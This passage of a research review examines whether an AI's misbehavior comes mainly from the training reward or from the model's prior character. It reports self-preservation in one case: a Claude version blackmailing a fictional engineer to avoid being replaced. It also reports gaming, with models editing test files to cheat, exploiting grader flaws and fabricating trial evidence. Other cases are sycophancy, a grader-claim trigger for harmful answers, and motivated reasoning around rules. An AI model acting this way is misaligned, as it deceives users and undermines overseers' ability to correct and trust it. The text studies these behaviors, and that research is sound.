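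The reward alone therefore cannot explain why training favored fabrication. The original models already invented about one claim per game, even though the prompt asked for honesty. Frequent fabrication and a trusting juror may have reinforced each other, as the model's habits and the judges' weaknesses did in the study of AI judges described earlier.

#### Lies or mistakes?

A model playing a prosecutor may invent a witness knowingly, or because it has lost track of the record. To find out which, Wei and colleagues collected 100 fabricated claims from each model at steps 0, 50 and 100. They showed the claims to versions of the model from all three steps and asked whether each one was true. They sometimes asked directly, with the evidence in view, and sometimes put the model back in the middle of the trial and had the judge interrupt with the question.

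Claims from later in training were easier to recognize as false, so the fabrications had become more blatant. But later versions of the models were worse at recognizing the same claims as false, and all versions did worse in the middle of the trial. Wei and colleagues conclude that some fabrications are deception and others are hallucination, in which the model fails to recognize that its own claim is unsupported.

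The answers during the trial are hard to interpret because a model that lies to win might also lie to the judge about having lied. The test also contained only false claims, so a trained model that had become more likely to answer "true" to everything would seem to have lost track of the evidence. The direct question avoids the first problem but not the second.

Better evidence comes from a later experiment, in which Wei and colleagues trained the models to tell real evidence from invented evidence while still rewarding them for changing the juror's mind. The models became almost perfect at spotting fabrications but used about as many misaligned strategies as before, so failing to recognize false claims was probably not the main cause. However, a model may be able to recognize a false claim when asked, yet not check its own claims as it writes.

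### Changing the model or changing the reward

Wei and colleagues' attempts to reduce the problem allow a rough comparison of the two accounts. Some changes gave the model better starting habits without changing the reward. The researchers defined all 42 strategies in the prompt and forbade the 11 misaligned ones. They also fine-tuned some models on 614 games without any misaligned strategies, played by the same model or by the stronger GPT-5.4-mini. Another change altered the objective by subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each kind of misaligned strategy the model used.

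The table shows the change in the number of misaligned strategies per game, with the 4B model first and the 8B model second.

| Change | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt | −6.2% / −13.8% | The benefit fades quickly |
| Rules and the model's own clean games | −19.2% / −27.2% | The benefit fades quickly |
| Rules and GPT-5.4-mini's clean games | −45.1% / −16.4% | The benefit shrinks but does not disappear |
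| Rules and a penalty | | −56.7% / −55.3% |
| Rules, GPT-5.4-mini's clean games and a penalty | | −72.1% / −60.5% |

When the reward still depended only on the juror's belief, better starting habits did not last well. In one game, the model listed the forbidden strategies in its reasoning and wrote that it would make no false claims, then presented an invented letter from the victim's secretary as evidence. Changing the reward had a larger and more lasting effect, as the objective-centered account predicts.

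The penalty worked better on coercion than on distortion. One possible reason is that it applies only once per game to each kind of strategy. Inventing a confession incurs a penalty of 0.3, but the model can then invent five more pieces of evidence without further penalty. Fabrication is also worthwhile whenever it raises the juror's belief by more than 0.3, and a juror who starts at 0.1 can move much further than that.

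A model's starting habits still mattered under the penalty. Training a model on its own clean games made little difference, but training it on GPT-5.4-mini's games made it use fewer misaligned strategies and become more persuasive. The 4B model's effect on the juror's belief grew by 31% and the 8B model's by 48.5%, compared with 27% and 26% without those games. The reward and penalty were the same with and without those games, so the better examples must have helped the models find honest arguments that worked. This is hard to explain on the strong objective-centered account, unless longer training would have removed the difference.

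All the penalized models also had the rules in their prompts, so the experiment does not show what a penalty would do alone. They also trained for up to 200 steps, while the models without a penalty trained for 100. The same model played the juror, assigned the penalties and counted the misaligned strategies, so some of the improvement might reflect tactics it failed to detect. The human check makes this less likely, because it included conversations from penalized models.

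Penalties can also limit sycophancy. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* trained Qwen3-4B on medical conversations that partly rewarded sycophancy and on a coding task with a loophole. It compared penalties with training prompts that openly ask for the bad behavior. The best methods prevented a significant increase in reward hacking with little loss of performance, but results varied between training runs.

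### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something similar happened outside the laboratory when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, changed the model's instructions two days later to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

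The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI said in an earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The warning signs before the release resembled those in Williams and colleagues' experiment. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

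The episode fits the objective-centered account, because the model became more sycophantic after users' approval became part of its reward. But OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and newer data, and it thinks each may have contributed. Restoring the old version reversed all of these changes, so the recovery does not show which ones caused the sycophancy. Flattery is also not always manipulative, although encouraging an angry user to act on impulse can exploit a weakness.

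OpenAI's explanation also implies that something was already pushing the model toward sycophancy before the update. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, looked for the source of this tendency in OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, three families of models whose developers published versions from each stage of training. They tested whether each version abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, echoed the user's opinions, and protected the user's self-image when giving advice.

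Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. On the advice test, supervised fine-tuning raised the rate from 41–53% to 74–84%, and preference training then changed it by no more than 4 percentage points. Across all nine combinations of model and test, preference training increased sycophancy in only four, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest later increase was in OLMo 3, whose rate of echoing opinions rose from 82% to 94% during a final stage of reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards.

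Yang and colleagues conclude that sycophancy mostly comes from pretraining and example conversations, which favors the disposition-centered account. However, the open models learned from prepared sets of preferences, not live ratings from their users. Thumbs-up ratings may therefore have contributed more to GPT-4o's sycophancy than preference training did to sycophancy in these models.

### Why the reward is only part of the explanation

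Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when a reward will increase a tendency the model already has. Their result extends the odds formula to cases in which some flattering replies earn more than others. If $p_0$ and $p$ are the rates of agreeing with a user's false belief before and after training, then

$$p-p_0=\frac{p_0(1-p_0)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}.$$

Here $m_1$ is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the starting model's agreeing replies, $m_0$ is the same average over its other replies, and $Z$ is the average over all its replies. Sycophancy rises exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$.

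Suppose 10% of a model's replies flatter the user. A tenth of those replies earn one point and the rest earn nothing, while every honest reply earns half a point. Flattery earns much less on average, and training with a penalty weight of 1 reduces it to 7% of replies. But with a penalty weight of 0.1, flattery rises to 62%, because training strongly favors the few flattering replies that score highest. Under the same reward and penalty, a second model that initially flattered just as often, but never in the high-scoring way, would end up flattering in less than 0.1% of its replies. Knowing the reward is therefore not enough to predict which behavior a model will learn.

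Shapira and colleagues also point out that a reward has almost no effect on a model that is already firm, because $p_0(1-p_0)$ is then close to zero. The earlier examples showed that this holds only if the reward advantage is small relative to the penalty weight. Wei and colleagues used a penalty weight of only 0.01. If the odds formula applied to their penalty, a reward advantage of 0.05 points would eventually multiply the odds of a tactic by about 150.

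The models in these experiments did not start with especially firm values. They were small, with between 2 and 27 billion parameters, and had only ordinary safety training or an instruction to be honest. Wei and colleagues' clean games came closest to strengthening a model's character, but they consisted of 614 examples of arguing a case properly, with no broader training in values such as honesty. Rewards for influence unsurprisingly overcame such weak resistance. A model with firmer values might have tried the same tactics less often, or used its persuasive skill on honest arguments that also earned rewards.

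## Does strong character training hold when the reward favors misbehavior?

Developers can give a model firmer values through character training. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested whether such values hold when reinforcement learning rewards what character training taught the model not to do. If the strong disposition-centered account is right, the forbidden behavior should stay rare even after it has earned rewards, whereas if the strong objective-centered account is right, character training should only delay it. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded harmful answers and cheating on coding tasks, not manipulation of people, so their results are only indirect evidence about it.

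### How researchers train a character

Companies reveal few details of their methods, so Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues published an open one in *Open Character Training* (2025). A researcher writes a constitution of about ten first-person statements that describe a character, such as a humorous or a caring assistant. A second model answers questions with the constitution provided, while the model in training answers them without it. Training shifts the model toward the in-character answers and away from its own. Finally, the model writes reflections on its character and talks with a copy of itself, and the researchers fine-tune it on these reflections and conversations.

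Maiya and colleagues trained each of three small models to adopt 11 different characters, including a sycophant and a saboteur. They also ranked about 150 traits by how strongly each model tended to express them. Character training raised the average correlation between the three models' rankings from 0.44 to 0.87, so models with different starting tendencies became more alike. The trained characters also held up better than characters set by a prompt alone when given prompts designed to break them, but Maiya and colleagues did not test them against an opposing reward.

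Khursheed and colleagues started from gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI that reasons in writing before it answers. Their constitution had five rules: never game an evaluation, be honest, avoid serious harm, favor America, and prefer six cheeses common in America to six European ones. The original model rarely chose the American option or the favored cheeses, so these two preferences showed how much of the constitution a model had learned.

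The researchers wrote three versions of the constitution, which differed mainly in the reason for following the rules. The "bare" version gave no reason. The "assigned" version gave the reason that the model's constitution assigned them. The "value-grounded" version derived the other rules from loyalty to America. For example, under this version the model should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI.

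The training had three stages:

- Synthetic document fine-tuning trained the model on generated documents that described the rules in many settings.
- Supervised fine-tuning used answers that gpt-oss-20b had written with the constitution in its prompt. The researchers kept the answers and reasoning that followed the constitution, then removed the constitution from the prompt, so the model learned to follow rules it could not see.
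- Reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a judge model found consistent with the constitution.

The finished models almost always chose the listed cheese and the American company, but other parts of the character were weaker. On one set of impossible coding tasks, the models cheated about as often as the original model. In simulated office scenarios where a model could leak confidential documents, harmful actions rose from 2.4% of samples to 9.6% with the assigned rules and 6.5% with the bare ones. *Side Effects of Character Training* similarly reports that most character-trained models adopt their intended values but also change in other ways.

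Some models also acquire a trained character better than others. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to make four models cautious with money and other resources. All four played the cautious character well when a prompt described it. After training, the two Gemma models behaved about the same without the prompt, but the two Qwen models improved much less. So if a model stops acting in character under an opposing reward, the experimenter needs evidence that it had acquired the character.

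### Rewarding harmful answers

Khursheed and colleagues created a conflict with the rule against harm by having another model reword harmful requests as math problems. For example, a request for five ways to make something at home became a request for the five production routes that maximize yield with household materials. The model in training received more reward for fuller answers to the reworded requests but lost reward for answering the same requests in plain words. The researchers then tested the model on 313 new harmful requests.

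Without character training, the share of reworded requests that received a seriously harmful answer rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. With character training, it reached 60% in that time. By 120 steps, the difference had almost disappeared.

In a variant, the researchers rewarded the model for following the constitution on all other prompts, while still rewarding harmful answers to the reworded requests. The table shows the rate of harmful answers under both setups.

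| Model | Reward on the other prompts | After 60 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Helpfulness | 82% | 92% |
| Character-trained | Helpfulness | 60% | 85–91% |
| Original | Following the constitution | 67% | Not tested |
| Character-trained | Following the constitution | 16–32% | 65% |

Character training helped most when the reward continued to support it. After 60 steps, combining character training with the constitution reward had kept harmful answers to between 16% and 32%, a larger reduction than the sum of their separate effects. But the rate kept climbing, averaging 65% by 120 steps.

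The rule against harm did not cause the delay. Khursheed and colleagues removed the rule from the bare constitution, repeated all three stages of character training and applied the same opposing reward. The resulting model reached 59% after 60 steps, in the middle of the range for the models trained with the rule.

A lower starting rate may explain the delay better. Before the opposing reward, the model with the bare rules gave harmful answers to 0.3% of the reworded requests, and the model without the harm rule started about as low. In each training step, a model answered 16 reworded harmful requests 16 times each. A rate of 8% would produce about 21 harmful answers to reinforce per step, while a rate of 0.3% would produce fewer than one. These figures are rough because the rates were measured on the test requests and are percentages of requests, not of individual answers. Still, they fit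 the result from the puzzle games that models take longer to learn a behavior they rarely try.

However, the models' starting rates poorly predicted their final rates. The original model went from 8% to 92%, which multiplied its odds of answering harmfully by about 130. The odds formula predicts that the same reward would multiply the bare-rules model's odds by the same factor, bringing that model to about 28%. Instead, the character-trained models reached at least 85%. A weak or absent penalty could explain the difference, but the strong objective-centered account predicts this kind of convergence between models with different priors.

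A model may learn to misbehave even if it had no measurable tendency to do so before training. Khursheed and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b, without character training, to answer harmful requests whenever the user claimed to be one of its graders. In tests before this training, the claim produced no harmful answers. After 150 steps, the model gave harmful answers to 96% of requests with the claim and less than 1% of the same requests without it. The researchers ran this training only once.

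The models that learned to answer math problems still refused nearly all the plain requests. Training may have given them a second persona for math problems and left their ordinary character largely intact.

### Motivated reasoning

The character-trained models retained their rules but argued that the rules didn't apply. One described a shiv, an improvised knife, as just a small weapon that the rule against harm didn't cover. Another, asked how to use stolen credit cards, reasoned that this was a non-lethal crime and caused no physical harm. This is motivated reasoning, in which a model argues for a conclusion it is already inclined to reach.

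By the end of training, the character-trained models began 92% of their harmful answers by arguing that their rules did not apply. The original model did this in only 34% of its harmful answers, and often gave no justification, treating the request as an ordinary optimization problem.

Part of this difference could come from the supervised fine-tuning stage, which taught the models to discuss their constitution while reasoning. A model needs an argument for getting past its rules only if it brings them up. To account for this, Khursheed and colleagues separately examined the harmful answers in which the model had called the request harmful or asked itself whether to answer. The character-trained models still narrowed the rule to exclude the request in about 72% of these cases, compared with 25% for the original model.

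Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, had found the same habit when the model was given the rules only after training. They rewarded Llama 3 8B Instruct for one behavior, then tested it with a constitution in the prompt that asked for the opposite. Some versions had learned to comply with harmful requests. Others had learned to recommend a small immediate payoff over a larger delayed one, or a safe option over a gamble, or the reverse of either.

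As training went on, the models followed the constitution less and showed more motivated reasoning. This happened with harmless choices as well as harmful requests. Models trained to recommend safe options justified going against a constitution that favored risk, and models trained to recommend risky options did the same with a constitution that favored safety. One model justified writing a racist essay by reasoning that the anger it caused would lead to social change.

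Howe and Carroll's main test may have encouraged motivated reasoning. The prompt for the harmless choices asked the model which answer it thought was right before taking it through the constitution, so the model committed to an answer first. When they simply told the model to follow the constitution, motivated reasoning usually still increased, though less steadily.

According to Khursheed and colleagues, Colognese and Ward (2026) found more motivated reasoning in models that were trained to have an anti-cheating character and then learned to cheat. That character had only one trait, so the effect does not seem to depend on a long constitution.

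The reasoning does influence the answer somewhat. When Khursheed and colleagues made each model begin its reasoning with a check against its constitution, 11 of the 12 trained models gave harmful answers less often than with a neutral opening. Putting the whole constitution in the prompt, with an instruction to consider it, lowered the rate in all 12. Neither reminder brought the rate close to its level before training on the opposing reward.

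For the most part, then, the models did what the reward favored, and their character affected how they justified it. An assistant rewarded for keeping subscribers might similarly keep its rule against manipulation but decide that the rule doesn't cover telling a lonely user how much it will miss her. The models hadn't lost their character entirely, or they would have had no rule to argue with. But a disposition that mainly shapes the justification does little to protect the user, and motivated reasoning can also make misbehavior harder for monitors to catch.

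### Rewarding cheating in code

For the second opposing reward, Khursheed and colleagues used coding environments that a model could pass by cheating, such as programming problems with test files it could edit. They trained the original model and the models with assigned and value-grounded rules for 50 steps. They then gave the models new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so no correct solution could pass. The prompt told the models to stop and report such tests.

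On one set of these tasks, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. The model with assigned rules ended at 52% and the one with value-grounded rules at 13%. Results varied so much between repeated runs that the researchers could not distinguish the two, so the lower figure may not be due to the value-grounded rules. When they trained the same two models on ordinary bug-fixing tasks with protected tests, cheating stayed at 0.5% with the assigned rules and rose to 6.4% with the value-grounded ones. The reward for cheating therefore accounts for nearly all of the increase with the assigned rules, but practice at coding may account for part of it with the value-grounded rules.

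Mixing questions about the constitution into training did not reduce cheating on these tasks, even though some of them concerned gaming a metric. The questions made up about a quarter of the training text, but each was a single exchange, whereas the coding tasks required many steps and tool use.

The same questions did seem to help on tasks that resembled them. School of Reward Hacks is a set of mostly non-coding tasks in which the prompt reveals a flaw in the grading, such as scoring a thank-you note by how often it contains words like "grateful". The two character-trained models exploited such flaws in 26% and 24% of answers when constitution questions were mixed into their training, and both did so in 37% when ordinary chat questions were added instead. Even after training only on the coding environments, they exploited the flaws about half as often as the original model. A model's character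 can therefore still show in conversation after it has stopped preventing cheating in code.

The reason given for the rules made little difference under either reward. All three constitutions led to similar rates of harmful answers and similar excuses. Li and colleagues had earlier found that explaining the values behind rules made models less likely to reinterpret the rules, but they did not reward the models for breaking them. Loyalty to one country is also an unusual basis for honesty, so better reasons might make more of a difference.

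Khursheed and colleagues tested one modestly sized model and ran character training once for each constitution. They also made the opposing rewards unusually strong. Half the prompts in the harmful-answer training were math rewrites, and every coding environment was open to cheating. The experiments show that such rewards can defeat character training, but weaker or less frequent rewards might not.

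### Evidence that good character can last

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) report more encouraging results in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement-learning data with conversations that rewarded 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. A comparison model received the same amount of training on ordinary data alone. The model trained on the traits scored better on 44 of 53 other tests, and its average score across all 53 was 9 percentage points higher.

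One of these tests comes fairly close to measuring manipulation, since it checks whether a model avoids encouraging unhealthy emotional reliance. Trait training raised the score from 0.825 to a perfect 1. It also raised the refusal rate on that test by 33 percentage points, so part of the improvement may come from refusals.

Jagadeesh and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to give bad medical advice and compared it with a version that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. The table shows how far each model's scores fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

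| Test | Before reinforcement learning | With trait training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's model specification | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The trait-trained model still learned to give worse medical advice, but its other behavior worsened much less. The character-trained models in the harmful-answer experiment followed the same pattern. After learning to give harmful answers, the original model lied more on a test that pressures models to state something they believe is false, while the character-trained models' lying barely increased.

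Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that the other model had gone through no reinforcement learning, so any long period of it might have provided the same protection. The fine-tuning also used examples of bad advice, and training on examples does not make a model search for whatever earns the highest score.

In another control, Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, and the model did not improve significantly on any of the ten tests they checked. The better character had therefore come from rewarding the traits, and not just from exposure to the conversations. This complicates the division between the two accounts, because what looks like a disposition at one stage of training can be the result of an earlier objective.

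*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (Singh, 2026) found a related effect in models trained with a reward for moral reasoning. Singh gave models ethical dilemmas and scored their choices for harm, deception, manipulation, selfishness and unfairness. Prompts that told the model to adopt an unethical persona raised the average score by 0.175 without the moral training and by 0.030 with it. Training with a random reward gave no such protection. Manipulation was one of five components of the score, and the pressure came from a prompt, which doesn't change the model's weights.

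#### Claude and the blackmail scenario

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examined misbehavior that included blackmail, which is closer to manipulation than cheating on code is. Earlier versions of Anthropic's Claude sometimes threatened to reveal a fictional engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. Kutasov and colleagues asked whether training had accidentally rewarded this behavior or had failed to replace what the model learned in pretraining.

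They favor the second explanation. Claude misbehaved more when a scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if it were continuing a story about another AI. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AI systems lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories did not involve blackmail. This is good evidence for the disposition-centered account because the training changed the behavior by changing the text the model learned from.

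Kutasov and colleagues also ran further reinforcement learning on versions of a smaller model with and without this preparation, and the prepared versions kept their advantage throughout. But the researchers had chosen environments that rewarded harmlessness, because these were the most likely to reduce misbehavior. The result shows that good character can persist when rewards support it. It does not rule out that other rewards in Claude's original training had encouraged the blackmail, and the researchers do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when cheating is rewarded.

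They also found that examples of good reasoning worked better than examples of good conduct alone. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant declined to misbehave lowered the average misbehavior rate on three scenarios only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. This need not conflict with Khursheed and colleagues' finding that different constitutions made little difference. They varied the reason behind the rules, but all their models learned from examples of reasoning about those rules.

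### Evidence that character is fragile

A very small amount of conflicting training can override a disposition. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose crews for trading ships. During midtraining, some models read documents about dispatchers who followed a charter of rules, and others read about dispatchers who maximized profit. All the models then learned the job from 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice.

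In tests where the motives conflicted, the charter model followed the charter 90% of the time and the profit model chose profit 92% of the time. Identical later training had left their different dispositions in place. The researchers then replaced 164 of the training examples, or 2%, with ones that favored the opposite motive. After that, the charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model chose profit 46% of the time. But when asked about its values, the charter model endorsed the charter about as often as before.

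Only the 164 conflicting examples, 2% of the fine-tuning set, gave the model evidence about which motive a dispatcher should have, because the rest fitted both motives equally well. This makes the result less strange than the 2% figure suggests. If we treat the choice rate as the model's belief about its own motive, a fall from 90% to 13% requires each conflicting example to be only about 2.5% more probable under the profit motive. The persona selection model can therefore explain the reversal, but the same reasoning implies that a disposition offers little resistance to consistent evidence against it.

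*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found a different kind of fragility. Models that learn to cheat on coding tasks can become broadly misaligned, apparently because they associate cheating with bad character. To try to break this association in advance, Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws. They then rewarded the model for cheating.

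The documents seemed to work, since the model spoke favorably of cheating, defended this view in debate and approved of its own cheating when shown examples. But after the reinforcement learning, it became more misaligned than a model that had never read the documents. Its runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined measure that included attempts at blackmail and framing a colleague for misconduct, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other model. A prompt during training that described cheating as acceptable did prevent the wider misalignment.

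Jose and Stastny used documents to link cheating with particular ethical views, an association the model did not already have, and models that learned to cheat adopted those views. They conclude that documents can create new associations more reliably than replace old ones. This supports the disposition-centered account in one respect, because the older association shaped how the model changed under the reward. Developers may therefore find it hard to correct such an association late in training, or to confirm the correction by asking the model what it believes.

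### Does character yield only to training that opposes it?

To reconcile these results, Khursheed and colleagues suggest that character may last when later training is unrelated to it but give way when later training rewards the opposite. This fits their results under two opposing rewards and the persistence of Claude's better behavior. They also cite earlier work in which the effects of training against scheming weakened only slightly when later reinforcement learning rewarded general capabilities.

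The control experiments show that unrelated training can also erode character. The models with assigned and value-grounded rules had almost always chosen the American company, but after training on ordinary bug fixing, they chose it only 60% and 77% of the time, respectively. That training did not reward a change of national loyalty. The models' lie rates also rose, from about 18% or 19% to 25% for one model and 23% for the other.

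Another control replaced the reworded harmful requests with harmless ones and kept the rest of the harmful-answer training. Preference for the American option ended between 19% and 89%, and no higher than 52% in the runs that still rewarded the constitution. Some of these runs began before the last stage of character training, when the preference was weaker, so erosion does not explain the whole shortfall. Harmful answers to math problems also rose to about 8%, the model's level before any of this training.

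Preference for the listed cheeses stayed at 90% or higher in the same control. Before character training, gpt-oss-20b had rarely chosen either the listed cheeses or the American companies, so Jose and Stastny's distinction between new and existing associations does not seem to explain the contrast. Khursheed and colleagues do not identify a cause.

Baines and colleagues provide further evidence that the effects of character training can weaken even when the reward doesn't oppose them. They replaced supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on tasks where following the charter and maximizing profit earned the same reward. With supervised fine-tuning, reading about the charter had raised the rate of charter-following by 34 percentage points. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, it raised the rate by only 8 points, and the models chose profit slightly more often than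 not. When the models could reason, they sometimes recalled phrases from the charter and then chose profit anyway. The differences between OpenAI's document-trained models also mostly stopped showing in conversation, although no reward opposed them.

The proposed reconciliation is therefore half right. A strong opposing reward overcame the trained character in the behavior it targeted, but character did not always last even when no reward opposed it. The odds formula cannot predict this kind of drift from one task to another.

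Whether the reward opposes the model's character still affects how far misbehavior spreads. In the simulated office scenarios, models rewarded for harmful answers took harmful actions 6 to 11 percentage points more often than models given harmless requests under the same helpfulness reward. Training on ordinary bug fixing did not increase harmful actions. A developer might therefore see a model's character weaken slightly under ordinary training, then change much more once a flaw in the reward starts to favor misbehavior.

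### Why manipulation might be different

None of these studies rewarded a character-trained model for manipulating people. The opposing rewards favored harmful answers, cheating or a profitable choice of crew. Lying, blackmail and emotional reliance appeared only as side effects or in separate tests.

Training a model to manipulate users could be harder than training it to give harmful answers. A model that explains how to misuse a stolen credit card is still doing what the user asked, so its habit of being helpful adds to the effect of the opposing reward. A streaming assistant that invents an account review is working against the user. Its helpfulness and honesty would both counteract the reward, so it might try the tactic less often.

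Manipulation could also be easier to excuse. The researchers' requests concerned weapons, drugs and crime, which a rule against serious harm plainly covers, yet the models found exceptions to it. The line between warmth and a guilt appeal is much less clear. An assistant could cross it gradually, with each reply slightly more manipulative than the last, without ever receiving a request it should obviously refuse.

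Khursheed and colleagues could have run a closer test, because their constitution's honesty rule forbids misleading people through omission or selective emphasis. Neither of the opposing rewards they used directly favored breaking that rule.

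## Does more reinforcement learning make the objective matter more?

If a reward gradually overrides a model's prior, the model's starting disposition should predict its behavior less and less as training continues.

In Khursheed and colleagues' harmful-answer experiment, the effect of character training grew, then shrank. The gap between the original model and the character-trained ones was less than 8 percentage points at first, widened to 22 after 60 steps, and narrowed to 7 or less after 120.

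The answer can depend on how long training runs. Suppose a manipulable reward adds the same amount to the log-odds of manipulation at every step, and that one model starts with a manipulation rate of 1% and another with 0.01%. After training has added 7 to the log-odds, the rates are 92% and 10%. After it has added 14, both are above 99%. A researcher who stopped at 7 would conclude that reinforcement learning makes dispositions matter more, while one who stopped at 14 would conclude that it makes them matter less.

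Percentages can also exaggerate how alike two models have become, because any two models that approach 100% end up close together. In the calculation, the models' log-odds stay 4.6 apart throughout. In the harmful-answer experiment, the models did become more alike, since the difference in their log-odds fell from about 3.4 to 1.1, then to between 0.1 and 0.7.

### How much training a rare behavior needs

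Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) measured how long rare behaviors take to spread. The company, which sells AI training, had a small Llama model write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word, with a separate training run for each word. The last column below gives the average gain in log-odds per step, calculated from the company's figures.

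| Rewarded word | Stories containing it before training | Steps until half of stories contained it | Gain per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 0.22 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 0.23 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 0.12 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 0.13 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (48% at step 100) | 0.06 |

"Forgotten" and "midnight" gained at the same speed, so "forgotten" reached the same level sooner only because it started at a higher rate. The rarer words also gained more slowly, probably because training has little to reinforce when a word hardly ever appears. A low starting rate can therefore delay a behavior both by leaving it further to rise and by slowing the rise. The lowest starting rates are rough estimates, since they would correspond to one, two and three appearances in 640 stories.

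Prime Intellect's experiment supports the claim that reinforcement learning can amplify rare behaviors that still appear during training. This is narrower than the company's conclusion that no behavior is too rare to amplify. With 128 stories per step, even "Tuesday" would have appeared about 20 times in a run at its starting rate. A one-in-a-million behavior, like the one in the earlier example, would usually not appear at all.

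The speed also depended on what else the model could learn. In another test, the model had to follow formatting rules while the company secretly rewarded the word "silver". When the rules were so strict that the model almost never satisfied them all, "silver" appeared in half of the answers after 38 steps. When the model could gradually get better at following the rules, this took 58 or 77 steps. A streaming assistant might similarly take longer to learn guilt appeals if it could still keep more subscribers by helping them better.

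Model families can differ in how readily they cheat even when they are equally capable of it. In *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI tried to get Qwen 3 models to cheat by training them with reinforcement learning on about 750 coding problems, whose grading programs had 26 kinds of flaw. The models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for flaws.

EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, then fine-tuned models from two families on 371 examples of cheating and tested them on 13 kinds of flaw that the examples did not cover. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS-20B each succeeded about 35% of the time. Without that request, GPT-OSS still cheated about 25% of the time and Qwen less than 5%.

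The researchers suspect the same reluctance explains why Qwen learned so slowly under reinforcement learning. If so, a model's prior largely determines how much compute a reward needs to change the model's behavior. But they had not yet run reinforcement learning on GPT-OSS, so they compared the families' willingness to cheat, not their learning speeds.

Differences in ability may not fade with training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that a model's pretraining loss, a measure of how well it predicts text, predicted its reasoning performance more closely after a lot of reinforcement learning than before any. Manipulating people also takes skill, so if two models grew further apart under a manipulable reward, one of them might be better at persuasion rather than more inclined to manipulate.

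The reasons for misbehavior may change along with its frequency. In EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on examples of cheating and searched its reasoning for words such as "exploit" or "bypass". At an early stage, the reasoning behind 35 of 56 successful exploits contained no such words, and the model seemed to have stumbled on them. Later, this was true of only 32 of 192. Those results come from training on examples, but reinforcement learning raises the same question. A model that cheats more after further training may have a stronger habit, or it may have started to work out what its grader rewards.

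### Changing what a model believes about its grader

It is hard to tell these possibilities apart by watching a model, because following the grader and following the developer lead to the same behavior whenever the grader rewards what the developer intended. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what models believed. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, were measuring reward-seeking, the degree to which a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Their method has four steps:

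1. Choose two equally good ways of doing something, such as two ways of building a list in the programming language Python.
2. Generate thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, from a fictional world in which the grader prefers one way and users prefer the other. Generate a second set in which each prefers the opposite.
3. Fine-tune one copy of the model on each set.
4. Give both copies the same tasks and compare how often they choose each way.

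Suppose the copy that read that the grader prefers an option chooses it at a rate of $q_1$, and the copy that read the opposite chooses it at a rate of $q_2$. The gap is the difference between their log-odds:

$$\log\frac{q_1}{1-q_1}-\log\frac{q_2}{1-q_2}.$$

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader, and a negative one means that it sides with the other party.

The conflict between the two parties is essential. In early experiments, the documents described only one party's preference, and models assumed the others agreed. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

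The documents describe each party's preferences but never show an AI system acting on them, so the model cannot simply copy the behavior. Højmark and colleagues also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because a model might not believe them or might recognize that it was being tested.

#### Testing the method on models with known targets

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right target for all three. When the grader and users preferred opposite coding styles, switching which style the grader preferred changed how often the grader-pleasing version used one of them by 81 percentage points.

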